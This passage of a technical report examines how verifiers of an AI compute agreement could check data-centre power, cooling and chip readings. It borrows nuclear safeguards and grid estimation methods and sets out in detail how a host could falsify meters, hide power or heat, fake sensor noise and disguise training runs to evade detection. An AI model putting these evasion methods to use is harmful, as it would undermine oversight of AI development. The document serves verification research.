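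The accuracy of D depends on which items the inspectors happen to pick. *Notes on the MUF-D statistic* (1987) warns that calculated detection probabilities can be far too high if they assume a normal distribution with the standard deviation from the case without falsification. In the example of the 110 containers, suppose measurement error alone gives D a standard deviation of 2 kilograms, and the inspectors raise an alarm when D falls below −3.3, which gives 5% false alarms. If D varied by the same amount around −8, they would detect the theft 99% of the time. But 19% of samples contain no empty container, and in those cases D looks the same as it would for an honest host, so the true detection probability is at most about 82%.

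MUF − D is also useful only for the parts of the balance that inspectors measure. For the rest, they rely on the host's figure. A host could admit that only 102 kilograms remain and record the other 8 as discarded in waste. The book inventory then falls to 102, the MUF is zero, and inspectors who remeasure the stock find nothing wrong. The IAEA calls such entries MUF tuners and warns that a host can use them to set the MUF to any value if nobody verifies them.

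### What the inspectors have to control themselves

Random remeasurement works only if the host can't rearrange the containers during the inspection. A host that could move full containers into place ahead of the inspectors would pass every time. Inspectors therefore use seals and cameras to track the containers and avoid measuring the same one twice. They can also seal material they haven't yet measured to keep it unchanged until they do.

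Inspectors can measure nuclear material again at a later inspection. The ending stock of one period is the beginning stock of the next, so the host has to maintain the false figure until it returns the material or finds another entry to hide the loss. If the 8 containers stay empty and the inspectors draw a fresh sample of 20 at the next inspection, the chance that at least one of the two samples reveals the diversion rises to 96%. Electrical power and computation don't remain in storage, so an inspector can't remeasure last month's power flow.

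If someone has compromised a security-critical part of an IAEA instrument, inspectors can't use its data as independent evidence. A state estimator, by contrast, keeps any reading that fits the others. The IAEA shares some equipment with hosts, but only under arrangements that preserve the independence of its findings. Sensor ownership is also a central question in the proposals for AI agreements.

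A material balance cannot detect material that was never recorded. To look for undeclared activity, inspectors wipe surfaces in and around a plant and analyse the traces. At some research reactors they also install a monitor that measures the temperature and flow of the cooling water and calculates how much heat the reactor has produced. The result can reveal that the host has used the reactor to make undeclared nuclear material, regardless of what is in its operating records.

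## The model applied to an AI facility's compute, power and cooling readings

Inspectors can calculate how much heat a research reactor has produced from the temperature and flow of its cooling water, and the same calculation works for a hall of computer chips. Since the chips' electricity turns into heat, an inspector can treat chip telemetry, electrical power and coolant heat as readings of one physical system, as a control centre does with measurements from a power grid.

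### From operations to watts to warm water

Kimpson and colleagues write the power of a computing machine as

P = rF + P₀

where F is the number of operations per second, r is the energy that each operation takes, and P₀ is the power that everything else draws. If r were constant, a power reading would reveal the number of operations, but r depends on how the host runs the chips. Richart, Paolini and colleagues (2026), in *Green 500*, ran the same benchmark calculation at two settings on 320 Nvidia H100 chips in Lausanne. It took 32.3 kilowatt-hours when each chip could draw up to 700 watts and 25.6 when the limit was 450. The linear model therefore begins with power and leaves the number of operations aside.

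The electricity that enters the site divides into two parts:

site power = IT load + overhead

Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the ratio of site power to IT load. A site with no overhead would have a PUE of 1.

The last link is the cooling. *A Digital Twin Framework for Liquid-cooled Supercomputers as Demonstrated at Exascale* (2024) gives the heat that water carries away as

heat = density × volume flow × heat capacity × temperature rise

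Multiplying the water's density by its volume flow gives the mass that passes each second. Warming a kilogram of water by one kelvin takes about 4,180 joules, so an IT load of 30 megawatts warms 718 kilograms a second by 10 kelvin. That load is realistic for a large machine. Frontier, the supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory that the framework models, runs at 8 to 30 megawatts and relies entirely on liquid cooling, according to *Co-Design Optimization for Data Center Cooling System via Digital Twin* (2026).

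### Five meters and two unknowns

Suppose a facility has a true IT load of 30 megawatts and an overhead of 6 megawatts. Its five readings are the power reported by the chips and servers themselves, the power at the rack meters, the power at the site feed, the heat in the coolant, and the power at a separate meter for the overhead. The IT load and the overhead determine all five readings, so the redundancy is three. The first two columns of numbers below are the measurement model H.

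| Reading | Coefficient of IT load | Coefficient of overhead | True value (MW) | False report (MW) | False report with a genuine site feed (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip telemetry | 1 | 0 | 30 | 20 | 20 |
| Rack meters | 1 | 0 | 30 | 20 | 20 |
| Site feed | 1 | 1 | 36 | 24 | 36 |
| Coolant heat | 1 | 0 | 30 | 20 | 20 |
| Overhead meter | 0 | 1 | 6 | 4 | 16 |

If the host controls every meter, it can report the first set of false values. These equal the true readings plus H times a shift of −10 megawatts in the IT load and −2 megawatts in the overhead, so the residual is zero. To match the false coolant figure, the host can report either a flow of 478 kilograms a second instead of 718, with the true temperature rise of 10 kelvin, or the true flow with a rise of 6.7 kelvin. The hidden 10 megawatts would run about 7,700 H100 chips, based on Scher and Thiergart's estimate that 100,000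 of them draw about 130 megawatts.

Adding more host-owned sensors would not change this. Operators of Summit, an earlier supercomputer at Oak Ridge, already compare the temperature and flow of the cooling water with the temperatures of its 27,756 graphics chips and 9,252 processors. *Literature Study on Operational Data Analytics Frameworks in Large-scale Computing Infrastructures* (2026) reports that Summit's nodes send 460,000 readings a second. These readings are highly redundant, but the stream compresses to about a megabyte a second, and a program that simulated a smaller workload could produce a false stream of the same size.

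A trusted meter limits the host's choices, under the same rank condition as in grids. How much it limits them depends on which meter is trusted.

| Trusted meter | What the host can still shift | Example of a false report (MW, in the order above) | Site power ÷ IT load |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | IT load and overhead | 20, 20, 24, 20, 4 | 1.2 |
| Overhead | IT load | 20, 20, 26, 20, 6 | 1.3 |
| Site feed | IT load, if overhead moves the opposite way | 20, 20, 36, 20, 16 | 1.8 |
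| Coolant heat | Overhead | 30, 30, 34, 30, 4 | 1.13 |
| Site feed and coolant heat | Nothing | – | 1.2 |

All the false reports have a residual of zero. A trusted overhead meter is almost useless alone, because the host can still hide 10 megawatts and report an ordinary PUE. A trusted coolant meter determines the IT load if all the heat from the computers passes through it. The meter consists of at least a flow meter and two thermometers, and the verifier has to secure them all. When the coolant warms by 10 kelvin, a one-kelvin error in either thermometer changes the measured IT load by a tenth, which is 3 megawatts here.

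Even when the feed and coolant readings are both genuine, the grid procedure could discard a good meter, as it did in the small grid. Suppose the host reports 20, 20 and 16 MW on the other three meters, and every meter has a standard deviation of 1 MW. The squared residuals add up to 71, far above the 5% alarm threshold of 7.8. The coolant meter has the largest normalized residual, 8.5, so the procedure discards it. The other four readings then fit perfectly and give the host's false IT load of 20 MW, whereas the two trusted meters alone give the true values of 30 and 6 MW.

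### How much overhead is plausible

If only the site feed is trusted, the host has to attribute the extra electricity to overhead. This passes the residual test, so the verifier needs a separate limit on PUE. The smallest IT load the host can then report is the trusted 36 megawatts divided by that limit.

| Highest PUE the verifier accepts | Smallest IT load the host can report (MW) | IT load the host can hide (MW) |
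|---|---|---|
| 1.11 | 32.4 | None, and an honest report fails |
| 1.2 | 30.0 | 0 |
| 1.3 | 27.7 | 2.3 |
| 1.5 | 24.0 | 6.0 |
| 1.8 | 20.0 | 10.0 |

The PUEs of honest sites differ enough to make choosing a limit difficult. Vercellino, Willard and colleagues (2026), in *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles*, put the overhead of large, modern AI sites at possibly less than a tenth of the total, which corresponds to a PUE below 1.11. Richart and colleagues estimate 1.3 for their university's data centre. A single limit for all sites would have to allow the higher figure, and an efficient host could use the difference to hide IT load. If its true PUE were 1.1, a 36-megawatt feed would support an IT load of 32.7 megawatts, but under a limit of 1.3 the host could report 27.7 megawatts and hide 5.

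The verifier could set a limit for each site from its cooling design, the weather and the performance of similar equipment. This limit would be much tighter, but it would depend on what the host says about the equipment. Richart and colleagues raise this problem for a proposed ranking of computers by carbon emissions, listing a data centre's PUE among the figures that owners declare and nobody can check. The host can also change the true overhead from day to day. Whoever controls the fans, clocks and idle states could lower it and use the saved power for hidden work, so Kimpson and colleagues allow a range instead of subtracting a known baseline from the power reading.

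### How closely honest readings agree

Genuine readings match exactly in the example, but on real machines they differ, often by a constant percentage because of where the meters are placed. The host can exploit any difference that the verifier must accept without knowing its cause.

The power meters inside the chips are accurate to about ±5%, according to Nvidia's documentation and an independent test cited by Vercellino and colleagues, who used these meters to measure AI jobs on H100 servers ten times a second. If the chips' errors are independent, they nearly cancel over thousands of chips. If all the chips read 5% low, a 30-megawatt facility draws 1.5 megawatts that the readings don't account for. The study can't show whether telemetry matches power at the feed, because its whole-facility figures come from a simulation that leaves out cooling and conversion losses.

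In what Scher and Thiergart call power accounting, a verifier calculates the expected power draw from the number and type of chips and compares it with the actual draw. When Vercellino and colleagues simulated a facility with 10 megawatts of AI servers, power peaked at about 7.3 megawatts even when jobs occupied every server, because training and fine-tuning rarely push the chips to their rated power. A verifier who expected the full 10 megawatts would overlook undeclared chips drawing up to 2.7 megawatts. Scher and Thiergart add that the comparison becomes difficult at sites that mix old and new chips, or AI chips and other equipment.

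Some power goes to power supplies, fans and switches between the wall and the servers. *Understanding Power and Energy Utilization in Large Scale Production Physics Simulation Codes* (2022) describes a comparison of server and wall-meter readings on the Sierra supercomputer, which has a wall meter for every 360 servers. To match the wall meters, the servers' readings had to be corrected for 15% in power-supply and other losses, plus 15 watts per server for network switches. Such a correction is reliable only if someone other than the host has measured it. If a trusted rack meter reads 30 megawatts, a host that loses 5% but claims to lose 15% can under-report its servers' power by 3 megawatts.

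Richart and colleagues used two kinds of meter on the same cluster, one inside the racks and one on the power rails above them. They ran the benchmark with a 700-watt limit and recorded an average of 274 kilowatts in the racks in their first campaign and 292 on the rails in a later one, a difference of about 6%. They attribute this difference to extra equipment on the rails, including cooling fans, and to slower sampling and noise in the rack readings. Some of it may have been a real increase in power use, since the technicians replaced faulty thermal pads between the campaigns and the cluster ran 3% faster the second time.

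Heat readings match power readings less closely. *From Facility to Application Sensor Data* (2019) describes a cluster that should be close to ideal for this comparison, because water cools everything in it, including the power supplies and switches, and the racks are insulated. The heat measured in the water was still only about 90% of the electrical power. The gap didn't grow when warmer water entered the system, which suggests that little heat was escaping through the insulation, so some of the gap may be meter error. At a 30-megawatt facility, a 10% gap would be 3 megawatts.

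*A Digital Twin Framework for Liquid-cooled Supercomputers as Demonstrated at Exascale* reports the closest published agreement. Its computer model of Frontier and the cooling plant predicted PUE to within 1.4% of the value from telemetry. This result is weaker evidence of agreement between heat and electricity than it looks, because the team calculated the power going into the cooling units from the heat that the water removed. It still shows that an operator can model its own plant closely enough to work out what the cooling readings would be under a different workload.

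A verifier could calibrate the meters against each other at the start and then watch for changes. If coolant heat came to 90% of the IT load during calibration, the verifier would expect 90% afterwards. But a host could run undeclared, air-cooled servers from the racks' power supply throughout the calibration. The coolant meter would not measure their heat, and the verifier would attribute the shortfall to the plant itself.

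### Power and heat that no meter covers

Suppose both the site feed and the coolant meter are genuine, and 10 of the 30 megawatts of IT load belong to a hidden cluster that needs another 2 megawatts of overhead. The meter readings then depend on how the host powers and cools that cluster.

| Hidden cluster's power | Hidden cluster's heat | Site feed (MW) | Coolant heat (MW) | Feed ÷ heat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
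| Through the meter | Through the meter | 36 | 30 | 1.2 |
| Through the meter | By another route | 36 | 20 | 1.8 |
| From another source | Through the meter | 24 | 30 | 0.8 |
| From another source | By another route | 24 | 20 | 1.2 |

If the host hides only the heat, the implied overhead is far too high. If it hides only the power supply, the computers appear to give off more energy as heat than they receive as electricity, which is impossible. If it hides both, every reading is true and the facility looks like one that really has an IT load of 20 megawatts. With both meters in place, the host must therefore build two secret systems, one for power and one for cooling, instead of one.

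The second power source could be a cable or a generator. Scher and Thiergart think a state could generate substantial power covertly, and note that the reactors on some aircraft carriers produce up to the low hundreds of megawatts of electricity. Baker and colleagues want inspectors to look for such sources. They also propose adapting the IAEA's design information verification, in which inspectors check a plant against its declared plans, to make sure a data centre has no hidden rooms for undeclared chips.

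Heat can avoid a meter without any secret construction, because many liquid-cooled machines still release some of it into the room. *Design of an energy aware petaflops class high performance cluster* (2023) describes a commercial system that captures about 80% of the servers' heat in water and leaves the rest to air cooling. *Modeling Liquid-Cooled Data Centers in EnergyPlus* (2026) expresses the split as

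heat in the liquid = (1 − φ) × processor power

heat in the room air = φ × processor power + losses from the backup power supply

where φ is the fraction of the processors' heat that the liquid misses. With a genuine coolant reading of 24 megawatts, the IT load is 24 if φ is zero and 30 if φ is 0.2. To tell these apart, the verifier also has to measure the heat in the air and allow for the losses that enter it from elsewhere.

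Measuring heat farther from the chips captures more of it but loses the distinction between IT load and overhead. At Frontier, heat passes through three water loops before the cooling towers release it, according to *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026). The power that chillers and pumps use also turns into heat. A reading of all the heat leaving the site would therefore be about 36 megawatts whether the IT load were 30 and the overhead 6, or 20 and 16. In the measurement model, this reading has the same row as the site feed, so trusting both still leaves a rank of one. Scher and Thiergart suggest using infrared satellite images to find operating data centres. These could reveal heat from a hidden generator or cluster, but they wouldn't separate computing from overhead inside a known site.

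Ordinary sites are complicated enough for an inspector to miss something even when nobody is hiding it. At the Swiss supercomputer Piz Daint, the compute cabinets used one power supply, and the blowers and cooling-loop pumps used another. *First Experiences With Validating and Using the Cray Power Management Database Tool* (2014) reports that the distribution units for the blowers couldn't send continuous readings, so the staff had to attach separate meters. Heat routes can also change with the seasons. Water from Lake Geneva cools the Lausanne cluster's racks in summer, but in winter the cluster's heat goes into the university's central heating. A verifier who mapped the site only in summer would miss the winter route.

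### Timing, noise and records

The host's readings also have to agree from one moment to the next. *Co-Design Optimization for Data Center Cooling System via Digital Twin* notes that liquid cooling loops respond to a change in load over minutes, whereas air cooling takes seconds. A simple model is

rate of change of coolant heat = (IT load − coolant heat) / τ

where τ is the delay of the loop. If τ is five minutes and the IT load jumps from 20 to 30 megawatts, the coolant carries 26.3 after five minutes, 28.6 after ten and 29.5 after fifteen. A host that reported 30 at once would fail a dynamic test. But it can put its false IT load through the same equation and report the result, and it can measure τ on its own equipment.

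A genuine site feed is more useful as a time series than as a daily total, because large training runs alternate between heavy computation and communication about once a second, which makes their power rise and fall. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) treats the overhead as constant and shows on simulated data that a meter at the feed can detect this cycle. In the example with a trusted feed, the host attributes 10 megawatts of computing to cooling and other overhead. If the hidden work is training, that supposed overhead would rise and fall about once a second, which would be hard to explain as the load from pumps and chillers. The coolant loop responds too slowly to show this cycle, so a heat meter can confirm the total energy but not the pattern.

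Genuine sensors also produce noise. *NoiSense* (2017) treats this noise as a fingerprint of the hardware and points out that a falsified constant reading lacks it. Multiplying every reading by two thirds, the simplest way to hide a third of the load, would also shrink the noise by a third. Subtracting 10 megawatts from each reading would preserve the noise but produce a negative load whenever the computers were nearly idle. A careful host would avoid both mistakes by simulating the smaller workload's readings, including their noise.

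Some relations inside the plant are not linear. In a fixed circuit of pipes, pump power rises roughly with the cube of the flow. If the coolant flow really fell from 718 to 478 kilograms a second, pump power would fall by about 70%. The host's false report lowers the whole overhead by a third. If the host had also cut a separate pump reading by a third, a verifier who saw that reading could notice the error. The host could correct it by reporting less power for the pumps and more for something else.

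A host falsifying its readings could also make a timing mistake. Richart and colleagues found that two of their four rail meters were about two seconds behind the others. They aligned the records afterwards by comparing small variations in mains frequency, which is the same on every cable. A verifier could align a trusted meter's readings with the host's in the same way, without relying on the host's clock. A two-second offset can matter because AI workloads change quickly. Vercellino and colleagues recorded an image-model training job on 16 servers whose power draw swung between about 12 and 48 kilowatts.

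These mistakes are most likely when different teams or suppliers run the chips, the electrical system and the cooling, and the host has to falsify all their records together. A host that has been reporting 24 megawatts also can't easily explain why a newly installed trusted meter reads 36, unless it stops the hidden work before the installation. Electricity bills from earlier years could reveal the same gap. Such inconsistencies would help catch a careless host or one that decided to cheat late, but a host that planned from the start could run one simulation of the false workload and generate every record from it. Honest operators already have much of the software. *Power-Flexible AI Data Centers* (2026) describes a model that estimates the power of whole racks from the readings of their graphics chips, trained and checked against rack meters from the cloud company Nebius. Given false chip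 readings, a model of this kind would produce matching rack readings.

### False readings in published studies of cooling

Researchers have studied false readings in cooling systems, but with a different attacker in mind. *Thermal Management in Large Data Centers* (2021), a review of security threats, warns that outsiders can compromise the networks of temperature sensors that many data centres use. It also covers tenants of a shared data centre who deliberately produce more heat than the cooling can remove. These attackers want to overheat servers or raise costs. The review also notes that the temperature inside a chip differs from the temperature of the air entering and leaving the server. A verifier therefore can't use normal chip temperatures to confirm that the room readings are right.

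*On False Data Injection Attack against Building Automation Systems* (2022) models an ordinary building in which an attacker falsifies the temperature reading to make the room appear too warm. The controller then runs the chiller, pump and fans harder, which uses more electricity. *Development of a hardware-In-the-Loop (HIL) testbed for cyber-physical security in smart buildings* (2022) includes an experiment labeled false data injection, although the attacker changes a target temperature rather than a sensor reading. The researchers set the supply air target to 95 °F for one hour. The room warmed from 75 to 80 °F, and the building took another three hours to recover.

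In both studies, the false value reaches the controller and changes how the building operates, which leaves physical evidence such as a higher electricity bill. A host can avoid this by sending the true readings to its own controllers and false ones to the verifier. The plant then runs normally, so the disturbances measured in these studies would not occur.

No published experiment appears to have tested coordinated false readings of computing, power and cooling at a data centre, so it is hard to say how often a real host would make the mistakes in timing, noise or pump power that could expose it.

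### Where the comparison with a grid breaks down

A facility has far fewer unknowns than a grid. Protecting every state quantity takes at least 299 trusted meters in the 300-bus test network, but only two in the five-meter example. Most of a facility's redundancy comes from measuring the same energy repeatedly as it passes from one stage to the next, whereas a grid's loops connect different flows. So the verifier can ignore most of the facility's sensors with little loss, and having many of them gives the host little advantage.

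The coefficients are much less dependable than in a power grid. A power line's reactance doesn't depend on who sends electricity along it, though the records may contain some error. The share of heat that reaches the coolant, the losses between the wall and the chip, and the energy per operation all depend on how the host builds and runs its equipment. The host can therefore use moving target defence against the verifier, altering the equipment so that the verifier's model goes out of date. It could then hide work even when the power and heat readings are genuine, because the verifier would interpret them using the wrong coefficients.

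Grid operators also know where their network ends, apart from occasional errors in the map. A verifier has to inspect the facility to establish its boundary, because the model has no equation for a cable that isn't on the plan. Two sound meters on an incomplete boundary can therefore be less useful than one on a complete boundary, even though two are better by the rank condition.

Unlike a grid operator, a data centre gets its power through a site feed from another organisation, the electricity company, which normally has its own meter and a financial reason to keep it accurate. In a dispute between a regulator and a private firm, this makes the site feed the easiest reading to obtain from outside the host's control. In an agreement between states, the electricity company may answer to the same government as the data centre, in which case the verifier would need its own meter.

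## Experiments on AI chips: what a genuine power reading leaves undetermined

A trusted meter on the site feed measures how much electricity a facility uses, but an AI agreement would limit computation. The verifier therefore also needs to know how many operations the chips carried out with that energy and whether those operations trained a model. Several studies published in 2026 tested how well a verifier can infer both from electrical readings when the host tries to mislead it.

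### The energy price of an operation

A chip uses energy when its circuits switch between 0 and 1, so the energy per operation depends on how much switching the operation causes. Kimpson and colleagues measured the energy per operation on an A100, an Nvidia AI chip, by running a matrix multiplication in 60 variants. They divided the energy used by the number of operations, which the matrix sizes determine exactly.

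| What the host can vary | Most expensive ÷ cheapest |
|---|---|
| Number format, from 32-bit floating point to 8-bit integers | 13.5 |
| The data in the matrices | 1.9 |
| Where the chip keeps the data | 1.04 |
| Voltage, which follows the clock speed | About 1.5 |

Calculations with short integers use much less circuitry than those with long floating-point numbers, and multiplying zeros leaves most of the circuits unchanged. The voltage figure is estimated from chip physics because the researchers could not set the clock speed on the computer system they used.

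The variants used between 0.786 and 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per operation, so a chip that draws 240 watts could be carrying out 305 trillion operations a second or only 12 trillion, depending on the variant. This is why the facility's measurement model began with power and left out the number of operations.

### A bound on covert computation

Kimpson and colleagues define β as the largest amount of covert computation that the metered energy can't rule out, expressed as a fraction of what the machine could compute in the same period at its peak rate in the declared number format. A β of 1 means the hidden work could equal that full capacity. β depends on h, the share of the capacity that the declared work uses.

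Energy sets one limit. The verifier doesn't know what data the declared work used or how much power the chip's overhead took, and so has to accept any total that honest work could have produced. A host that does the declared work as cheaply as possible can spend the difference on covert operations:

C_covert ≤ [(r_high − r_low) × C_declared + ΔE₀] / r_covert

C_covert and C_declared are the numbers of covert and declared operations. r_high and r_low are the highest and lowest energy per declared operation, r_covert is the lowest energy per covert operation, and ΔE₀ is the difference between the highest and lowest plausible overhead energy.

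The other limit is time, because covert work can run only in the fraction 1 − h of the period that the declared work leaves free. An A100's peak rate for 8-bit operations is twice its peak rate for 16-bit ones, so if the declared work is 16-bit and the covert work is 8-bit, the covert work can reach at most 2(1 − h).

For 16-bit declared work, the measured prices run from 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules. The cheapest covert operation costs 0.51, and the overhead can vary by 41.2 watts. At the chip's published peak of 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, a price of 0.51 picojoules comes to 159 watts. The two terms are then

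energy: (2.19 − 1.10)/0.51 × h + 41.2/159 = 2.14h + 0.26

capacity: 2(1 − h)

and β is the smaller of them.

| Declared share h | Energy term | Capacity term | β |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.47 | 1.80 | 0.47 |
| 0.216 | 0.72 | 1.57 | 0.72 |
| 0.42 | 1.16 | 1.16 | 1.16 |
| 0.79 | 1.95 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| 1.00 | 2.40 | 0 | 0 |

The worst case is h = 0.42, which leaves enough energy for covert work equal to 1.16 times the chip's 16-bit capacity. The declared work is then 131 trillion operations a second, which use 287 joules at the highest energy per operation and 144 at the lowest. The host can use the difference of 143 joules, plus 41 from the overhead, for covert work. At 0.51 picojoules per operation, those 184 joules are enough for about 361 trillion covert operations. The host chooses h, so the verifier has to plan for this worst case.

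An agreement could require hosts to keep their chips busy with declared work, since β falls to zero as h approaches 1. But in the tests, the A100 reached only 247 trillion 16-bit operations a second, or 79% of its published peak. A verifier who relied on published rates would therefore have to allow for a β of 0.42 even if an honest host ran the chip at full speed. Using the measured rates for both formats instead lowers the worst-case β from 1.16 to 0.91.

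The formula also assumes that every quantity takes its most favourable value for the host at once, which may be impossible on a real chip. Kimpson and colleagues therefore tested how much covert work they could hide in practice. They compared an honest run with a cheating run that did the same declared work with less energy and used the saved energy for covert operations. The cheating run passed if its energy stayed below the honest average plus three standard deviations. At h = 0.216 it hid 0.41 of the machine's capacity, while the formula allows 0.72. The true worst case for this chip is therefore between 0.41 and 1.16, provided the verifier can confirm the declared number format.

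### What the bound assumes

The bound requires both a trusted meter and that the declared work ran. If the host declares work at h = 0.42 but doesn't run it, the host can also use the energy that the verifier attributes to that work for covert operations. By the same arithmetic, the host could fill the whole period with 8-bit covert work, which is 2.0 on the scale of β, and stay within the energy the verifier accepts. Even with a perfect meter, the verifier would have to rerun portions of the declared work, as Baker and colleagues propose.

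Kimpson and colleagues read the energy from the A100's own telemetry counter rather than a trusted meter, which was reasonable in a laboratory where nobody was trying to deceive them. Nvidia publishes no accuracy figure for that counter on this chip, so the researchers allowed for an error of 5%. A meter on the power feed would also record cooling and conversion losses, which vary, so β would be larger there. The researchers don't extend the formula to a whole facility, where the host could also choose how to spread the declared work over many chips.

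### From 1.16 to 0.059

The bound becomes much tighter if the verifier knows more about the declared work or can rule out some kinds of covert work. The conditions in the next table are cumulative from top to bottom.

| Added condition | Worst-case β |
|---|---|
| The declared work used its declared number format | 1.16 |
| The verifier has rerun the declared work and measured its energy, at a known clock speed | 0.34 |
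| The covert work costs at least as much per operation as a measured piece of a language model | 0.071 |
| The chip was in use throughout, so its overhead can't be that of a cold chip | 0.059 |

Rerunning the work replaces the range of 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules with a single measured value. Some uncertainty remains because the verifier's chips differ slightly from the host's. Kimpson and colleagues assume a gap of 0.05 picojoules, based on differences of 2–3% between A100s. A gap of 0.2 picojoules, which they consider for chips from different makers, would give a β of about 0.54 instead of 0.34. The verifier also has to know the clock speed and where the chip kept its data. Without the clock speed, the voltage is unknown and β stays near 1. No method of reading the clock independently of the host is ready for use.

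The largest remaining reduction, from 0.34 to 0.071, comes from assuming that the host wants to compute something useful. The figure of 0.51 picojoules for covert computation is for multiplying zeros, which produces nothing useful. When the researchers ran a layer of a trained language model on real text, the figure was at least 2.53 picojoules, though they don't claim that all useful computation takes that much energy. Applying this assumption alone to the headline figure gives a β of about 0.40, so it helps considerably even if the verifier can't rerun the work at a known clock speed.

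The difference between 0.40 and 0.059 would matter for a treaty. If the figures for one chip held for each of 100,000 A100s, a host that could hide 0.40 of their capacity would reach 10²⁶ covert operations, the reporting threshold in the withdrawn US executive order, in about three months. A host that could hide 0.059 would take about 21 months.

### Telling training from other work

Total energy doesn't show how a chip's current rises and falls over time, and this pattern can reveal what kind of work the chip is doing. Inference, the use of a finished model, needs only a forward pass, in which data flow through the model to produce an output. Training adds a backward pass, which calculates how to correct the model, and an update of its parameters. The update is limited mainly by memory speed, so it uses less power than the other phases. When many chips train one model, they also pause regularly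 to exchange results.

Researchers have looked for these patterns at several points between the chip and the site's power supply. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) used nine readings that Nvidia chips report about themselves, including power, temperature and memory use. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) measured current with a probe clamped around the power cables of an H200, a newer Nvidia chip. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) used a similar probe but compared the current only with recordings of declared work. Kimpson and colleagues simulated a meter that covers a whole facility.

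| Study | Reading | Data | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | Chip telemetry, once a second | 1,404 runs on nine chip models | 98.2% accuracy in separating training from everything else |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | Current probe, 10 million times a second | 1,610 five-second traces from one chip | 97% accuracy in separating training, inference and non-AI work |
| Kimpson | Current probe, 200,000 times a second | 23.4 hours from one chip | At least 99.9% of training windows flagged |
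| Kimpson and colleagues | Facility meter, 20 times a second | Simulated five-minute traces | At least 96% of undisguised training detected at 1% false alarms |

These percentages measure different things. The 98.2% reflects both missed training and false alarms. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier wrongly flagged 3.06% of the 30-second windows that contained no training. If such errors were spread evenly, one chip doing only permitted work would cause about 88 false alarms a day.

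Gargiulo and Kulp's 97% comes from the 930 undisguised traces in their set. They tested the classifier on models it had not been trained on, but all the recordings came from one chip. The inference recordings covered models processing prompts but not generating text, which is a large part of what deployed language models do.

Kimpson tested how well this result carries over to other recordings by applying two classifiers that Gargiulo and Kulp had published to his own data. The version trained on disguised examples detected all three runs in which training shared the chip with declared inference, but it also flagged every window in which a model was only reading prompts. The other version flagged 2.4% of those windows and missed the hardest of the three runs completely. These results show that a verifier can't assume the same accuracy elsewhere. They don't refute the 97% figure, because the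 two studies used different equipment settings and models of very different sizes.

The probe responds only to variations in current faster than about 34 cycles a second, so it can't measure total energy as an energy meter does, and it gives no direct way to calculate β. Reducing its sampling rate 256-fold lowered accuracy only from 97% to 95%, because most of the useful variation is below 20,000 cycles a second.

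### What a facility meter can detect

The rapid changes inside one chip are hard to distinguish at the site feed, but the regular pauses of a large training run are still visible. The frequency of these pauses drifts as chips slow down or wait for one another, so a test for one fixed frequency soon stops working. Kimpson and colleagues instead divide each five-minute trace into overlapping 16-second frames and search for the strongest frequency that changes only gradually from one frame to the next.

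In simulations, this method detected every undisguised training run at moderate drift and 96% at the largest drift tested. The best test for a fixed frequency detected 98% without drift but only 23% at moderate drift. The meter has to take at least two readings a second and average each over no more than half a second. Averaging over one second smooths out a rhythm of about one cycle a second, so detection dropped to 32%. An electricity company's billing record adds up energy over many minutes, so it would help check total energy use but not find training.

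Batch inference, other repetitive programs and a chip's own power management can all produce a regular rhythm in power draw, so the rhythm doesn't prove training. On an A100, Kimpson and colleagues found a power-management cycle that repeats roughly every two to three seconds. They set the alarm threshold using simulated inference that hasn't been checked against real power traces. The simulated training draws on published measurements, but the researchers had no recording from a real facility with many chips. A single chip is a poor substitute because it has no other chips to wait for. On one A100, the training rhythm changed the power draw by only about 0.4%.

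### What disguise costs the host

All four studies tested a host that changes its workload to make training harder to recognise. The next table gives the results for the hardest disguise in each of the three studies that try to recognise training directly.

| Reading | Detection of the hardest disguise | Measured cost to the host |
|---|---|---|
| Chip telemetry | 43% | None reported |
| Current probe | 48–88%, or at least 98% with an extra rule | 34–69% lower training throughput |
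| Simulated facility meter | 27% of five-minute windows, but 87% of runs within a day | 93% more computation for the same result |

Rahman and Tajdari tested 20 families of disguise over five rounds, adding new families and retraining the classifier each time. After retraining, it detected every disguise it had seen. When they withheld each family in turn from the training data, the classifier detected 92% of the withheld disguises on average, but less than 90% for five of the families. The 43% figure is for a host that had a copy of the previous classifier, but detection was only 59% for one first-round disguise, when the host had no copy. On machines with up to eight chips working together, the classifier detected at least 99.6% of disguised training, even from families it hadn't seen.

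They argue that energy will eventually limit any disguise. A backward pass takes about twice as many operations as a forward pass, so training on a piece of text takes about three times as much energy as inference on it. But the verifier doesn't know how much text the chip processed, and inference on three times as much text would use a similar amount of energy. The energy used per operation can also vary by a factor of two within one number format, as the A100 measurements show.

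Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier detected at least 99% of training under three of their four disguises, even though it had not been trained on the disguise being tested. The fourth reduced detection to between 48% and 88%. Adding a rule based on the brief fall in power during a parameter update raised this to at least 98%. They designed the rule to catch that disguise, so the 98% is weaker evidence of how well it would work against a new one. The four disguises slowed training by 28–69%, and at 69% a training run would take more than three times as long.

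At the facility meter, only one kind of disguise worked well. Kimpson and colleagues tested eight kinds at 46 settings, and the detector caught at least 95% of windows at 43 of those settings. They then found a variant of the most effective kind that hid 73% of windows. It didn't reduce the number of training steps per hour, but the model learned less from the same computation. In tests on a small language model, the host needed 93% more computation to reach the same result, or 81% more after tuning. An earlier version hid fewer windows and needed 267% more computation. Hiding more windows therefore didn't always take more computation, and a host that kept looking might find a method that needs less.

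A test that combines the evidence from successive windows over a whole day flagged 87% of the runs that used the strongest disguise, with a false-alarm rate of about one in a thousand runs. The verifier couldn't catch all the rest by waiting longer, because in 25 of the 200 simulated runs the evidence didn't grow over time on average.

### Checking for declared work instead

A classifier trained to recognise forbidden work depends on useful examples of it. Kimpson's alternative learns only what the declared work looks like and raises an alarm when the current departs from it. The verifier records the permitted workloads on the host's own chips as a reference, using some recordings to fit the model and others to set the alarm threshold.

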